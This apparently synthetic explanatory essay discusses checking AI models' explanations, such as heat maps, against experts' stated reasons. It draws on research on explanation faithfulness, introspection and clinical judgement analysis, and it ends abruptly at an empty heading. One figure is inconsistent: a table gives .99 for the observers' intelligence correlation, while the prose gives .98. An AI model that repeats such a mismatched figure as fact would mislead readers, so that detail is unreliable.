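# Checking AI reasoning against experts' explanations of their own judgements

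## What is compared when a model's reasons are checked against an expert's

Many AI models reach accurate answers through calculations that nobody can follow step by step. A model that reads X-rays, for example, may have learned from thousands of labelled images without anyone telling it what to look for. Even if it does well on tests, it may rely on a shortcut, a factor that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Researchers therefore often compare the factors a model appears to rely on with those that experts say they use. If the two match, researchers tend to conclude that the model is sound, meaning that it gets answers right by using factors that will still predict the outcome in the cases it will be used on.

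### A breast density model and its heat maps

For example, Triqui and Kaid-Slimane trained a neural network to sort mammograms into two neighbouring categories of breast density (*Addressing Clinical Ambiguity in Breast Density Assessment*, 2026). Radiologists grade density on a four-step scale from A (almost entirely fatty) to D (extremely dense), and they often disagree about the boundary between B and C. The boundary matters because dense tissue raises the risk of cancer and can hide a tumour. On 2,321 test images from 479 patients, the network matched the reference label 87% of the time.

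The researchers then made heat maps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image that contributed most to the network's output. Two radiologists, one of them a co-author, scored the maps for 100 randomly drawn test cases as fully aligned, partly aligned or misaligned with the tissue a radiologist would consider relevant. After discussing their disagreements, they settled on 54 fully aligned, 31 partly aligned and 15 misaligned.

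Triqui and Kaid-Slimane used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of ratings agree beyond what chance would produce. It is defined as $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The kappa between the two radiologists was 0.82. Given how often each of them used each score, they would have agreed on about 39% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed on about 89%. The kappa between the model's explanations and the radiologists' consensus was 0.85. Triqui and Kaid-Slimane concluded from this that the model's predictions were clinically consistent and "based on anatomically meaningful structures".

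The kappa of 0.85 is hard to interpret because kappa needs two ratings of the same cases, and the authors do not explain where the model's ratings came from. The ratings cannot have been density categories, because the authors also report 87% exact agreement, which would give a kappa of only about 0.74 with two categories of nearly equal size. Yet the authors compare the 0.85 with published figures for how well radiologists agree about density itself, and infer that the model performs at about the level of experts. A radiologist can think that a heat map sits on the right tissue and still disagree with the model's answer. For example, the authors list ten cases that the network got wrong and record "full" agreement for nine of them, including all five in which it put a category B breast in the denser category.

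The radiologists also never wrote down their own reasons for these cases. They saw the maps first and then decided whether the maps looked right.

### Five things the comparison can merge

In a simpler, invented case, a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a model gives the same diagnosis from the same X-ray. "The reasons" could refer to at least five different things here.

| | In the example | How an evaluator could find out |
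|---|---|---|
| The expert's stated factors: the considerations the expert says led to the judgement | A white patch in the lower right lung | Ask the radiologist |
| The expert's factors in use: the considerations that change the judgement when they change | The patch, and a referral note that mentions fever | Show the same X-ray with a different note |
| The predictive factors: whatever predicts the true outcome | The patch, the fever, and a faint haze that few readers notice | Follow patients until later tests settle the diagnosis |
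| The factors in the model's explanation | A heat map that is brightest over the lower right lung | Run the explanation method |
| The model's factors in use | The contrast typical of portable X-ray machines, which this hospital keeps for its sickest patients | Change the contrast and see whether the answer changes |

In this example, the heat map covers the patch the radiologist named, so an evaluator who compares the two will probably call the model sound. But a sound model uses factors that will keep predicting pneumonia, and this one doesn't. In a hospital that X-rays everyone on portable machines, it would report pneumonia in healthy people. This flaw doesn't show in the heat map, which marks only a place in the image, because the patch and the contrast of the lung are in the same place. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review from April 2026, lists scanner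 artefacts among the shortcuts models use and adds that heat maps rarely separate what drove a prediction from what merely goes along with it.

The evaluator has compared the factors the radiologist stated with the model's explanation, and has drawn a conclusion about whether the model uses the factors that predict pneumonia. This conclusion assumes that the explanation shows what the model really used, and that the factors the radiologist stated do predict pneumonia.

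People usually assume that a radiologist's stated factors are predictive because the radiologist has a good record. But that record comes from judgements based on the factors in use, so it supports the stated factors only as far as the two match. If the radiologist relied on the referral note as much as on the patch, years of correct diagnoses are weak evidence of how well the patch predicts pneumonia by itself. Any further claim that the stated factors are predictive needs its own evidence, such as a study that follows patients with and without the patch.

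A stated factor can be a good reason for a judgement without being its cause. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, the reasons for which a person acts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax would reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but ministers may have introduced it to profit from their shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) contains the classic statement of the general point that someone can have a reason for an action and perform it, yet do so because of something else. Bondy and Carter likewise point out in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for other, bad ones.

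In the X-ray example, the patch justifies the diagnosis whether or not it led the radiologist to it. The patch is therefore useful to mention to a colleague, and it may well be predictive. But it is weak evidence of how the radiologist reached the diagnosis, since people can sincerely misreport their own reasons. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, gives this as one reason to doubt that human explanations can serve as the correct answers when researchers mark a language model's explanations. Tan also found that researchers who collect such explanations ask people quite different questions. One team asked for the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, while another asked for all the words that reflect the sentiment of a review. The reasons an expert gives therefore depend partly on what the evaluator asks.

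The "true outcome" may itself be a human judgement. Tan distinguishes emulation tasks, in which the label is a human judgement, from discovery tasks, in which it comes from an outside process, such as the effect of a medical treatment. Pneumonia confirmed by later tests is an outside outcome. Radiologists assigned the breast density labels, so a model that predicts them well has learned to predict how radiologists would classify a breast. For that task, the experts are close to being right by definition. The density labels cannot show whether the same factors predict cancer or which tumours a mammogram will miss.

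### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers have a fairly settled vocabulary for the gap between a model's explanation and the factors it actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though they credit the distinction to earlier work. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a human reader. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, if a developer trains a second program on explanations that people wrote, and has it write a paragraph to accompany each of the model's decisions, the paragraphs will probably be plausible, but nothing guarantees that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge could read such an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake it for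 the model's actual reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to tell whether an explanation was accurate would not need the explanation. Helping people do better is not enough to show that explanations are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights reflect nothing about how the model works.

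By these definitions, the radiologists in the breast density study measured plausibility. A 2026 systematic review, *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, also classes agreement between heat maps and clinicians' markings as plausibility. It found human-centred validation in only 8% of the studies it covered, so Triqui and Kaid-Slimane did more than most. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), a framework by US Food and Drug Administration staff writing in their own name, recommends measuring plausibility and faithfulness separately. It describes a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information printed in the background of the image. A heat map that highlighted the background would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would be faithful, and useful because it would expose the shortcut.

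The opposite failure is harder to spot. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that works in two stages. The first stage selects words from a film review, and the second decides from those words alone whether the review is favourable. One review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but expresses disappointment that it is so short. The first stage has learned that "Iran" tends to go with bad reviews, but its training rewards it for selecting the words that people would select. So it passes on "disappointed", and the second stage answers "negative". The highlighted word looks like a sensible reason, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the answer to "positive". Training a model to give the reasons experts give can therefore make its reasons more plausible without changing the factors it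 uses.

Faithfulness would be the better thing to measure, but there is no agreed way to measure it yet. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect measures that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, trace the difficulty to the lack of any ground truth, meaning a known correct explanation to compare the others with. They propose checking whether several explanation methods agree. Since methods can agree and all be wrong, they think agreement should count only if the methods also give different explanations for different models.

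That proviso also applies to agreement with experts. Triqui and Kaid-Slimane's radiologists found 85 of the 100 maps at least partly aligned, but they did not score maps from an untrained network or from one known to use a shortcut, so it is unknown how many of those maps they would have rated the same way.

### What the evaluator wants to know

How much this matters depends on the evaluator's purpose. Some evaluators want to know whether the model judges as the expert does, which is a reasonable question for Triqui and Kaid-Slimane, who hope their system will make density readings more uniform. The relevant comparison is then between the factors the expert actually uses and those the model uses. Stated factors and heat maps are indirect evidence of both. A more direct test would change one feature of a case at a time and check whether the expert's and the model's answers change together.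 A model that passed would also share the expert's blind spots.

A hospital that has to account for a decision to a patient, or a court that has to review one, is more likely to ask whether the model's reasons are defensible. Experts' stated factors are a fair standard for this kind of justification, since they reflect what the profession accepts as a reason. But the reasons under review still have to be the model's own, because even an excellent argument is no justification for how the model reached a decision if it played no part in that decision. This is presumably why *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, a theoretical paper from December 2025 on biomedical decisions, treats faithfulness as a requirement and plausibility as important but not essential.

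Another question is whether the model is sound, meaning that it will work on new cases. Experts cannot settle this by approving or disapproving of an explanation. *Radiomics and deep learning for immune checkpoint inhibitor outcomes* is a September 2026 review of models that use scans to predict how cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy. It treats a heat map that highlights a plausible part of a tumour as a hypothesis to test. It also accepts that a model can be clinically useful without a complete explanation, provided that its probabilities are accurate, it is safe, and it performs well on outside data. The most direct evidence of soundness comes from running the model on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Triqui and Kaid-Slimane kept their test patients separate from their training patients but drew both from a single dataset, and they call for trials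 at several centres before clinical use.

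## How people arrive at the reasons they give

Evaluators usually ask experts which factors they considered after the experts have made their judgement. The best-known account of how people answer such questions is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977). They argued that people who explain a judgement seldom look back at the process that produced it. Instead, people apply a causal theory, a general belief about what causes what, and name whatever would plausibly lead to that kind of judgement. This may feel like introspection, or observing one's own mental processes, but Nisbett and Wilson thought it was closer to guessing why someone else made the judgement.

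In "Telling More Than We Can Know", Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a person who enjoyed a party and says it was because of the people there. They suspect that this person worked out why people in general enjoy parties, then checked only that no enemies were among the guests. They trace such theories about causes to several origins. Some are explicit rules, as when a driver says she stopped because the light changed. Others are assumptions people absorb from their culture, such as that flowers please whoever receives them, or patterns people think they have noticed in themselves, such as being grumpy after a bad round of golf. When none of these fits, people may pick a cause because it resembles the effect.

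Nisbett and Wilson did not think most causal theories are false, but even a true theory gives the wrong answer if something else caused the judgement this time. People should therefore be right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and has few plausible alternatives, and wrong when they did not notice it or would never suspect it. If so, a radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia will probably mention a white patch on the X-ray whether or not it changed the diagnosis, because that diagnosis is usually based on white patches.

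### Causes that people missed

Nisbett and Wilson supported this account with a review of earlier research and several small experiments of their own. In the most famous experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it. The researchers guessed that shoppers hold off from choosing the first items they see in case something better follows.

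The shoppers may have paid no attention to position, but in another experiment the participants remembered the cause and still did not connect it with what they did. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent, expecting that pair to bring to mind Tide, an American brand. Across eight tests, memorising the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

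When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected their answers. But the number who agreed was a poor guide to the number affected. Nobody reported an influence on some answers, while on others far more people reported one than the researchers estimated had been affected, in one case more than twice as many.

People also named causes that had made no difference. In another experiment, some of the 90 students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. Of those students, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, although their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched without the noise. Experts explaining a judgement could likewise leave out a factor that influenced it or include one that had no effect.

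### The job applicant and the observer comparison

Nisbett and Wilson also report an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tests the account more directly, because it combines a judgement that people should explain well with others that they should explain badly. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors independently:

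- whether the file made clear that the applicant was physically attractive
- whether it gave her a superb academic record
- whether it mentioned that she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk
- whether it mentioned that she had been in a serious car accident
- whether the reader expected to meet her

The readers then judged how much they liked the applicant, how sympathetic she would be to clients' problems, how intelligent she was and how flexible she would be. The true effect of a factor on a judgement was the mean rating from readers whose version included the factor minus the mean rating from readers whose version did not, or $\bar{y}_{\text{with}} - \bar{y}_{\text{without}}$.

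Readers also rated how far the factors had raised or lowered each of their judgements. Nisbett and Bellows put similar questions to a separate group, the observers, who never saw a file. They asked the observers, for example, to suppose they knew someone was attractive and to say how that would influence how much they liked her. The researchers averaged each group's answers and calculated how closely the two sets of averages correlated.

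| Judgement | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |

The readers' reports of what influenced their intelligence judgements correlated .94 with the true effects, while their reports on the other three judgements bore little relation to the true effects. The observers' predictions correlated .98 with the true effects for intelligence and were about as inaccurate as the readers' reports on the other judgements. Most people know that a superb academic record makes someone seem intelligent, so readers could report this influence without introspection, and their accuracy is not good evidence of self-knowledge.

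The observer comparison tests whether people report their own reasons better than outsiders can guess them. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that even a highly accurate report should not count as evidence of introspection unless it is more accurate than the guesses of outsiders who have only a general description of the case. However, a tie does not prove that the person had no inside knowledge, because two people can reach the same right answer in different ways. A person who does better than the observers may also be drawing on private facts rather than introspection, as in Nisbett and Wilson's example of someone who knows from experience that he loathes strangers who slap him on the back.

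The correlations in the table are also less precise than they look. Each appears to rest on only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. With so few points, the usual 95% interval around −.31 runs from about −.94 to .79. Averaging hides any readers who did know what had influenced them. In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that people had some access to their mental processes. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983), a thesis that reviews the dispute, describes the correlations Smith and Miller found between individuals' reports and their own ratings as small but significant.

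Several critics also objected that each reader saw only one version of the file. A reader whose applicant spilled the coffee could not see how she would have judged the same applicant without the spill. According to MacCoun, Nisbett and a colleague, Ross, replied that ordinary life is like this too. People meet a warm Belgian psychology instructor or a cold one, never two who differ only in warmth.

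Later researchers gave each person many cases to judge, and their results conflicted. In a 1981 experiment that MacCoun describes, Wright and Rip had 140 high-school students and their parents rank hypothetical colleges. The participants reported what had influenced their own rankings more accurately than their relatives could. Weiss and Brown had women record their mood every day for two months, along with possible influences such as the weather and the day of the week. The women's beliefs about what had affected their mood differed greatly from the statistical estimates and were almost identical to outsiders' beliefs.

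### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) say in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* that this line of research had come to a standstill by the late 1980s. They thought this was partly because researchers had no clear cases of confabulation in healthy people to compare with genuine reports. Confabulation means sincerely giving a reason that did not produce the judgement it is meant to explain. In 2005 the group found a way to create such cases on demand.

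Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the researchers used a card trick to swap the photographs after the choice, then asked participants why they had chosen the face they were now looking at. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the swaps. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

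In most of the other trials, people gave reasons for a choice they had not made. In a later experiment, one participant looking at a face they had rejected said they had chosen it for the eyes, and added, "I like big eyes".

In that later experiment, which the 2006 paper analyses, 80 participants each chose one face from each of 15 pairs, with four seconds for each choice. They explained six of their choices, and the researchers had swapped the photographs in three of those six. Participants noticed 27.5% of the swaps. After removing those trials and some unusable recordings, the researchers had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 explanations of swapped ones. Some were short, averaging 20 words. For others, the experimenter nodded and asked follow-up questions to keep the participant talking for up to a minute, and these averaged 97 words.

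If people had looked inward to explain their real choices and made up their explanations of the swapped ones, the two sets of explanations should differ somewhere. Johansson and colleagues counted pauses, laughter, nouns, positive and negative adjectives, words of uncertainty such as "perhaps", and features that other researchers have linked to lying, such as a lack of first-person pronouns. They found two significant differences, both in the long explanations. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words about real choices and 7.8% of the words about swapped ones, and positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005. Their table lists 47 comparisons for the newer explanations, and at the usual 5% threshold chance alone would produce about two significant results.

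The participants who explained a swapped choice were confabulating, because whatever they said about the face in front of them could not have made them choose the other one. This doesn't show that they also confabulated about their real choices, since a true explanation can use the same kinds of words as a false one. But the experiment does show that a confabulated explanation can be fluent, detailed and confident, so an evaluator cannot tell from the way an expert talks whether the expert used the stated factors. It doesn't establish how often experts confabulate. Participants had four seconds to choose between strangers' faces, whereas a radiologist who has studied an X-ray for several minutes might well notice if someone replaced it.

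### Reasons and causes

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their experiments. They had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some of the causes they studied may have been necessary for a response without being its main cause, so people who named something else may have been partly right. Some shoppers may also have realised that an item's position affected their choice but denied it to avoid looking foolish.

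They also had not told participants in advance to watch their own thinking, and they accepted that people might do better if warned or coached. They concluded that people's access to their own mental processes is too poor for them to answer accurately when asked seconds or minutes later.

In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, the philosopher Sandis (2015) raises the more basic objection that Nisbett and Wilson confused the considerations people act on with what causes people to have those considerations. He imagines a Professor Moody, who believes that he marks purely on merit although his moods affect his marking. On a bad day, Moody finds an essay's reference to the singer Julio Iglesias pedestrian, whereas on another day he might have found it imaginative. His mood explains why he thought the reference was pedestrian, but he acted on that thought when he chose the mark, so he reports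 his reason correctly.

Sandis thinks the same could be true of the shoppers. The position of the right-most stockings may have made them seem smoother, and a shopper may then have chosen them for that reason. She would then have given her real reason, even though the stockings were not actually smoother. He adds that the interviewers asked people for their reasons, and might have heard different answers if they had asked about causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophy article about the stockings study, makes the related argument that sceptics have tested introspection on the psychological causes of a decision process, when they should have tested it on the process itself.

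This reply works well for the stockings study but less well elsewhere. Nisbett and Bellows asked their readers how much each factor had influenced each judgement, so the readers' mistakes did not come from being asked for reasons instead of causes. Choice blindness is even harder for Sandis to answer. If someone explains a swapped choice by citing a feature of the face in front of them, they cannot have acted on that feature, because it belongs to a face they rejected.

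Sandis's distinction helps decide whether one of Moody's marks is defensible, because that depends on the considerations Moody acted on. But Moody's mood is still one of his factors in use. An evaluator who compared a marking model only with the reasons Moody gives would not learn that his marks depend on his mood, and could not tell whether a model trained on those marks had picked up the same inconsistency.

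### People who knew their own weights

The strongest evidence that people can report what influenced them comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), a set of five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. Of these, 723 made choices and the other 421 served as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In the film study, participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen, so their choices had a small real consequence.

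Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers compared these ratings with the weights that best explained the same person's 100 choices. In the standard model of such choices, a home has the value

$$V = \sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is how the home scores on attribute $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives that attribute. People tend to choose the home with the higher value, so their choices reveal the weights. For example, someone who keeps choosing the larger home even when its kitchen is worse must give size a high weight.

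Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts in people's thinking. Some people base their decision on a single attribute. Others treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or look only at which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. The standard model was the best fit for only 40% of participants. Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighs attributes in the standard way, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption made people look less self-aware than they were.

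The average correlation between a person's reported weights and the fitted ones was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. Some of this agreement was easy to achieve, because about half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it to score close to 1. Without such people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants were less good at describing how they had combined the attributes. Only 35% to 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had and had not used, though guessing would have given about 17%.

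The results for the weights surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the rental task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for the weights. Their mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Their average prediction for the shortcuts was almost exactly right.

The researchers then compared the participants with observers who were harder to beat than Nisbett and Bellows's. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The participants had no such bonus, but their reports still beat the observers' by an average of 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Participants therefore knew something they could not have worked out just by watching themselves choose or by thinking about how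 people in general choose.

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely source of this knowledge but do not claim to have proved it. People might instead remember earlier decisions about where to live, or have theories about their own tastes that an outsider wouldn't share. Two findings count against these alternatives. Participants with more experience of such choices were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to the participant did no better than other observers.

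Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Nothing the researchers tested reliably predicted it, including questionnaires about self-reflection and insight, a test of attention, a measure of reasoning ability and experience with that kind of choice. Some of the variation may be noise, because each person's correlation rests on only nine attributes. Still, people who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably better at reporting how they had chosen, so an expert's belief in their own self-knowledge is probably a poor reason to trust the factors they state.

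### When reports tend to be accurate

People did much better in the more recent study, by Morris and colleagues, than in the job-applicant experiment, and several differences between the two could explain why.

| | Nisbett and Bellows | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cases for each person | One file | 100 choices |
| Where the factors appeared | Mostly within a long file | In a table of nine attributes |
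| Advance notice | None | An instruction to attend to how they were choosing, but no mention of a later report |
| What people judged | Another person's qualities, and their liking for her | Which home or film they preferred |
| How the researchers found the true influences | Differences between groups of readers | Each person's own choices |

The list of attributes probably made a large difference. A participant who has seen the same nine attributes a hundred times knows what could have mattered and only has to say how much each one did. The shoppers would have had to think of position for themselves. Morris and colleagues also put the attributes and the two options in random order and asked only about the nine attributes, so someone who tended to pick whichever home came first could still have scored well. The researchers suggest a harder test, in which a subtle visual cue shifts people's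 choices and the participants then have to report how their choices changed.

It is less clear whether the instruction to pay attention helped. In a 1982 study that MacCoun describes, Kraut and Lewis warned all their participants that they would have to report what had influenced their judgements. The reports correlated .42 with the true influences, but only .15 once the researchers controlled for what uninformed observers would have expected. MacCoun had students rate how much they would like 32 fictitious people. To test the effect of instructions, he told some students to pay careful attention to how they used the information and asked others to think aloud. The students' reports were better than chance overall, but neither instruction made them significantly more accurate.

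Choices based on taste may also be unusually easy to explain. Someone who hates traffic noise probably knew this before the experiment. There was no correct home to choose, so participants had little reason to worry that their criteria were wrong. A diagnosis, by contrast, can be wrong, and a radiologist knows which reasons colleagues would accept. The participants in both experiments were lay people, so neither result directly shows how well experts report on judgements in their own field.

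Across this research, people most accurately report what influenced them when the factor was easy to notice and most people would expect it to matter. In a second experiment, Wright and Rip tested the effect of expectations by leading some participants to rely heavily on factors that people normally ignore. Those participants reported their influences less accurately than participants who had relied on conventional factors.

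Nisbett and Wilson list several kinds of influence that people should be especially likely to miss, including the order of cases, contrast with the previous case, the surroundings, another person's tone of voice or posture, and something not happening. By this reasoning, a radiologist should be fairly good at reporting that a white patch influenced their judgement, but poor at reporting that the patch looked mild because the previous patient's X-ray was much worse.

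Nisbett and Wilson expected delay to make reports worse as well, because people would forget the real influences and fall back on stereotyped explanations. The evidence is mixed. In a 1980 experiment by White, people who reported immediately were more accurate about three of five traits than people who reported a week later, but MacCoun found no significant difference.

People can also report accurately because they used the same causal theory to make a judgement as they later use to explain it. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, repeated part of the job-applicant experiment with 96 management students. They varied three of the original factors: the academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident. They told half the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a human resources director would, and the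 other half to memorise as many details as they could. All the students then made four judgements about her and reported what had influenced them.

Across the twelve combinations of factor and judgement, the reports of students who had formed an impression correlated only .25 with the true effects, compared with .97 for students who had memorised details. The two groups gave similar reports, which correlated .85 with each other, but they had judged the applicant differently. For example, students who had formed an impression tended to hold the car accident against her, while those who had memorised details thought it made her more sensitive to other people's problems, as popular belief would suggest.

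Beauvois and Cambon argue that people who form an impression draw conclusions as they read and lose track of what led to those conclusions. Students who had only memorised details had drawn few conclusions before they were questioned, so they probably worked out their answers from their causal theories. That would explain why their reports, which cited the same theories, were accurate.

Experts often learn explicit rules for weighing evidence, and Nisbett and Wilson expected this to make professionals fairly accurate about how much weight they give each factor. They proposed controls to distinguish remembering such rules from introspection. But Beauvois and Cambon point out that a causal theory can guide someone's judgements without being valid. An expert who follows a taught rule may correctly describe the factors they use even if those factors predict the outcome badly.

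## How experts' stated factors compare with the factors that predict their judgements

Psychologists check experts' accounts of their own judgements mainly by judgement analysis. An expert judges dozens of cases, and researchers estimate statistically how much each piece of information affected the judgements. They then compare these estimates with the factors the expert says mattered. Morris and colleagues used a version of this method to study lay people's choices of homes and films. The results for professionals are more mixed.

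### From judgements to weights

Researchers in this field call any piece of information available to a judge, such as a patient's age or a test result, a cue. The cue weight is how strongly that cue influences the judgement.

Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, asked 28 Irish general practitioners about a fictional patient called James, who had chronic back pain. They wrote 34 versions of James with the same medical history but different values for five cues: his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. The doctors rated each version from 1 to 6, once for how severe the case was and once for the risk of future disability. The researchers then fitted a separate regression to each doctor's answers to each question. With $k$ cues, the equation is

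$$Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

where $Y_s$ is the doctor's judgement, $X_j$ is the value of cue $j$, $\beta_{s,j}$ is the weight of that cue and $\varepsilon_s$ is whatever the cues leave unexplained. The regression finds the weights that bring the predicted judgements as close as possible to the real ones. Because cues come in different units, researchers usually put them all on a common scale first, so that a larger weight means a stronger influence.

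Dwyer and colleagues converted each doctor's weights into percentages. Current pain received 98% of the weight in one doctor's severity ratings, while mobility received 90% in another's. The weights also depended on what the doctor was rating. Motivation was not the most important cue for any doctor rating severity, but it was for 39% of doctors rating future risk. An evaluator comparing a model with a doctor therefore has to ask the doctor about the same judgement the model makes.

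For the typical doctor, the five weights accounted for 80% of the variation in the severity ratings and 74% of the variation in the risk ratings. The remaining variation could come from inconsistency or from the doctor using the cues in a way that the equation cannot represent.

Researchers also ask the expert to state a weight for each cue, often by dividing 100 points among the cues, and calculate how closely the stated weights correlate with the fitted ones. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995), a thesis on British family doctors, repeats the psychologist Hoffman's warning that an equation with fitted weights reproduces the pattern of a person's judgements without revealing the process behind them. The pattern is still enough to identify factors in use, which are defined by their effect on the judgement.

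### Adding the true outcome

A doctor's weights do not show whether those are good weights to have. To find out, researchers use the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. They fit a second equation that predicts the true outcome from the same cues:

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e$$

Here $Y_e$ is the actual outcome, and the weights $\beta_{e,j}$ show how well each cue predicts it. The model is named after its diagram, in which the cues stand between the outcome and the judge like a lens.

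In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) applied the lens model to the judgements of 34 experienced nurses and 63 student nurses. The participants read five vital signs for each of 25 patients and judged whether the patient was at risk of rapid deterioration. They did this first on paper and then with a patient simulator and a bedside monitor. The cases came from real records, so the researchers knew which patients had gone into intensive care, needed resuscitation or died.

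Yang and Thompson calculated weights from simple correlations instead of a regression. The weight of cue $i$ was

$$rw_i = \frac{|r_{Y_s X_i}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} |r_{Y_s X_j}|}$$

which is the size of the correlation between that cue and the nurse's judgements, divided by the total for all five cues. They calculated the outcome weights in the same way. The results for the paper cases were:

| Cue | Median weight in the participants' judgements | Weight in predicting the outcome |
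|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | .275 | .320 |
| Heart rate | .265 | .248 |
| Level of consciousness | .245 | .301 |
| Temperature | .149 | .052 |
| Systolic blood pressure | .057 | .079 |

The participants gave temperature almost three times the weight it should have had, and the simulator did not correct this. A sound model for this task would give temperature less weight than nurses do, so it would agree with them less closely than a model that overweighted it as they do.

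The exact weights may be inaccurate because simple correlations cannot separate the effects of cues that occur together. If feverish patients tend to have fast heartbeats, temperature would get some weight even for a nurse who looked only at heart rate. Yang and Thompson also didn't ask the nurses to state their weights, so the study compares the factors they used with predictive factors but leaves out stated factors.

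The lens model also shows what an expert's accuracy consists of. The lens model equation is

$$r_a = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

where $r_a$ is the correlation between the judgements and the true outcomes. $R_e$ measures how well the cues can predict the outcome at all, and $R_s$ measures how closely the judge's own equation fits the judgements. $G$ is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, so it shows how well the judge's weighting matches the one that works. $C$ picks up any further agreement that the two equations miss, for example because both the judge and the outcome depend on a cue that the researchers left out.

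Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, averaged these quantities over 259 sets of judgements from 78 papers. Accuracy averaged .55, matching .81, predictability .79, consistency .80 and $C$ .05. With average predictability and consistency, a judge with perfect matching would reach an accuracy of only about .63. Matching also averaged lower with more than three cues (.71) than with two or three (.88), and most professional judgements involve more than three.

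An expert's record therefore depends partly on things other than the factors the expert uses. Harries describes a study by Tape and colleagues in which doctors in Illinois, Nebraska and Virginia differed in how accurately they judged whether patients had pneumonia. The available signs also predicted pneumonia less well in Illinois than in the other two states. A doctor who moved between these states could become more or less accurate without changing how much weight they gave each sign.

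Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated how accurate the judges would have been if they had applied their own weights with perfect consistency. The estimate averaged .64, compared with the .55 they achieved. A model that learned only to imitate an expert could therefore outperform that expert while relying on the same factors, including any bad ones.

### Stockbrokers and family doctors

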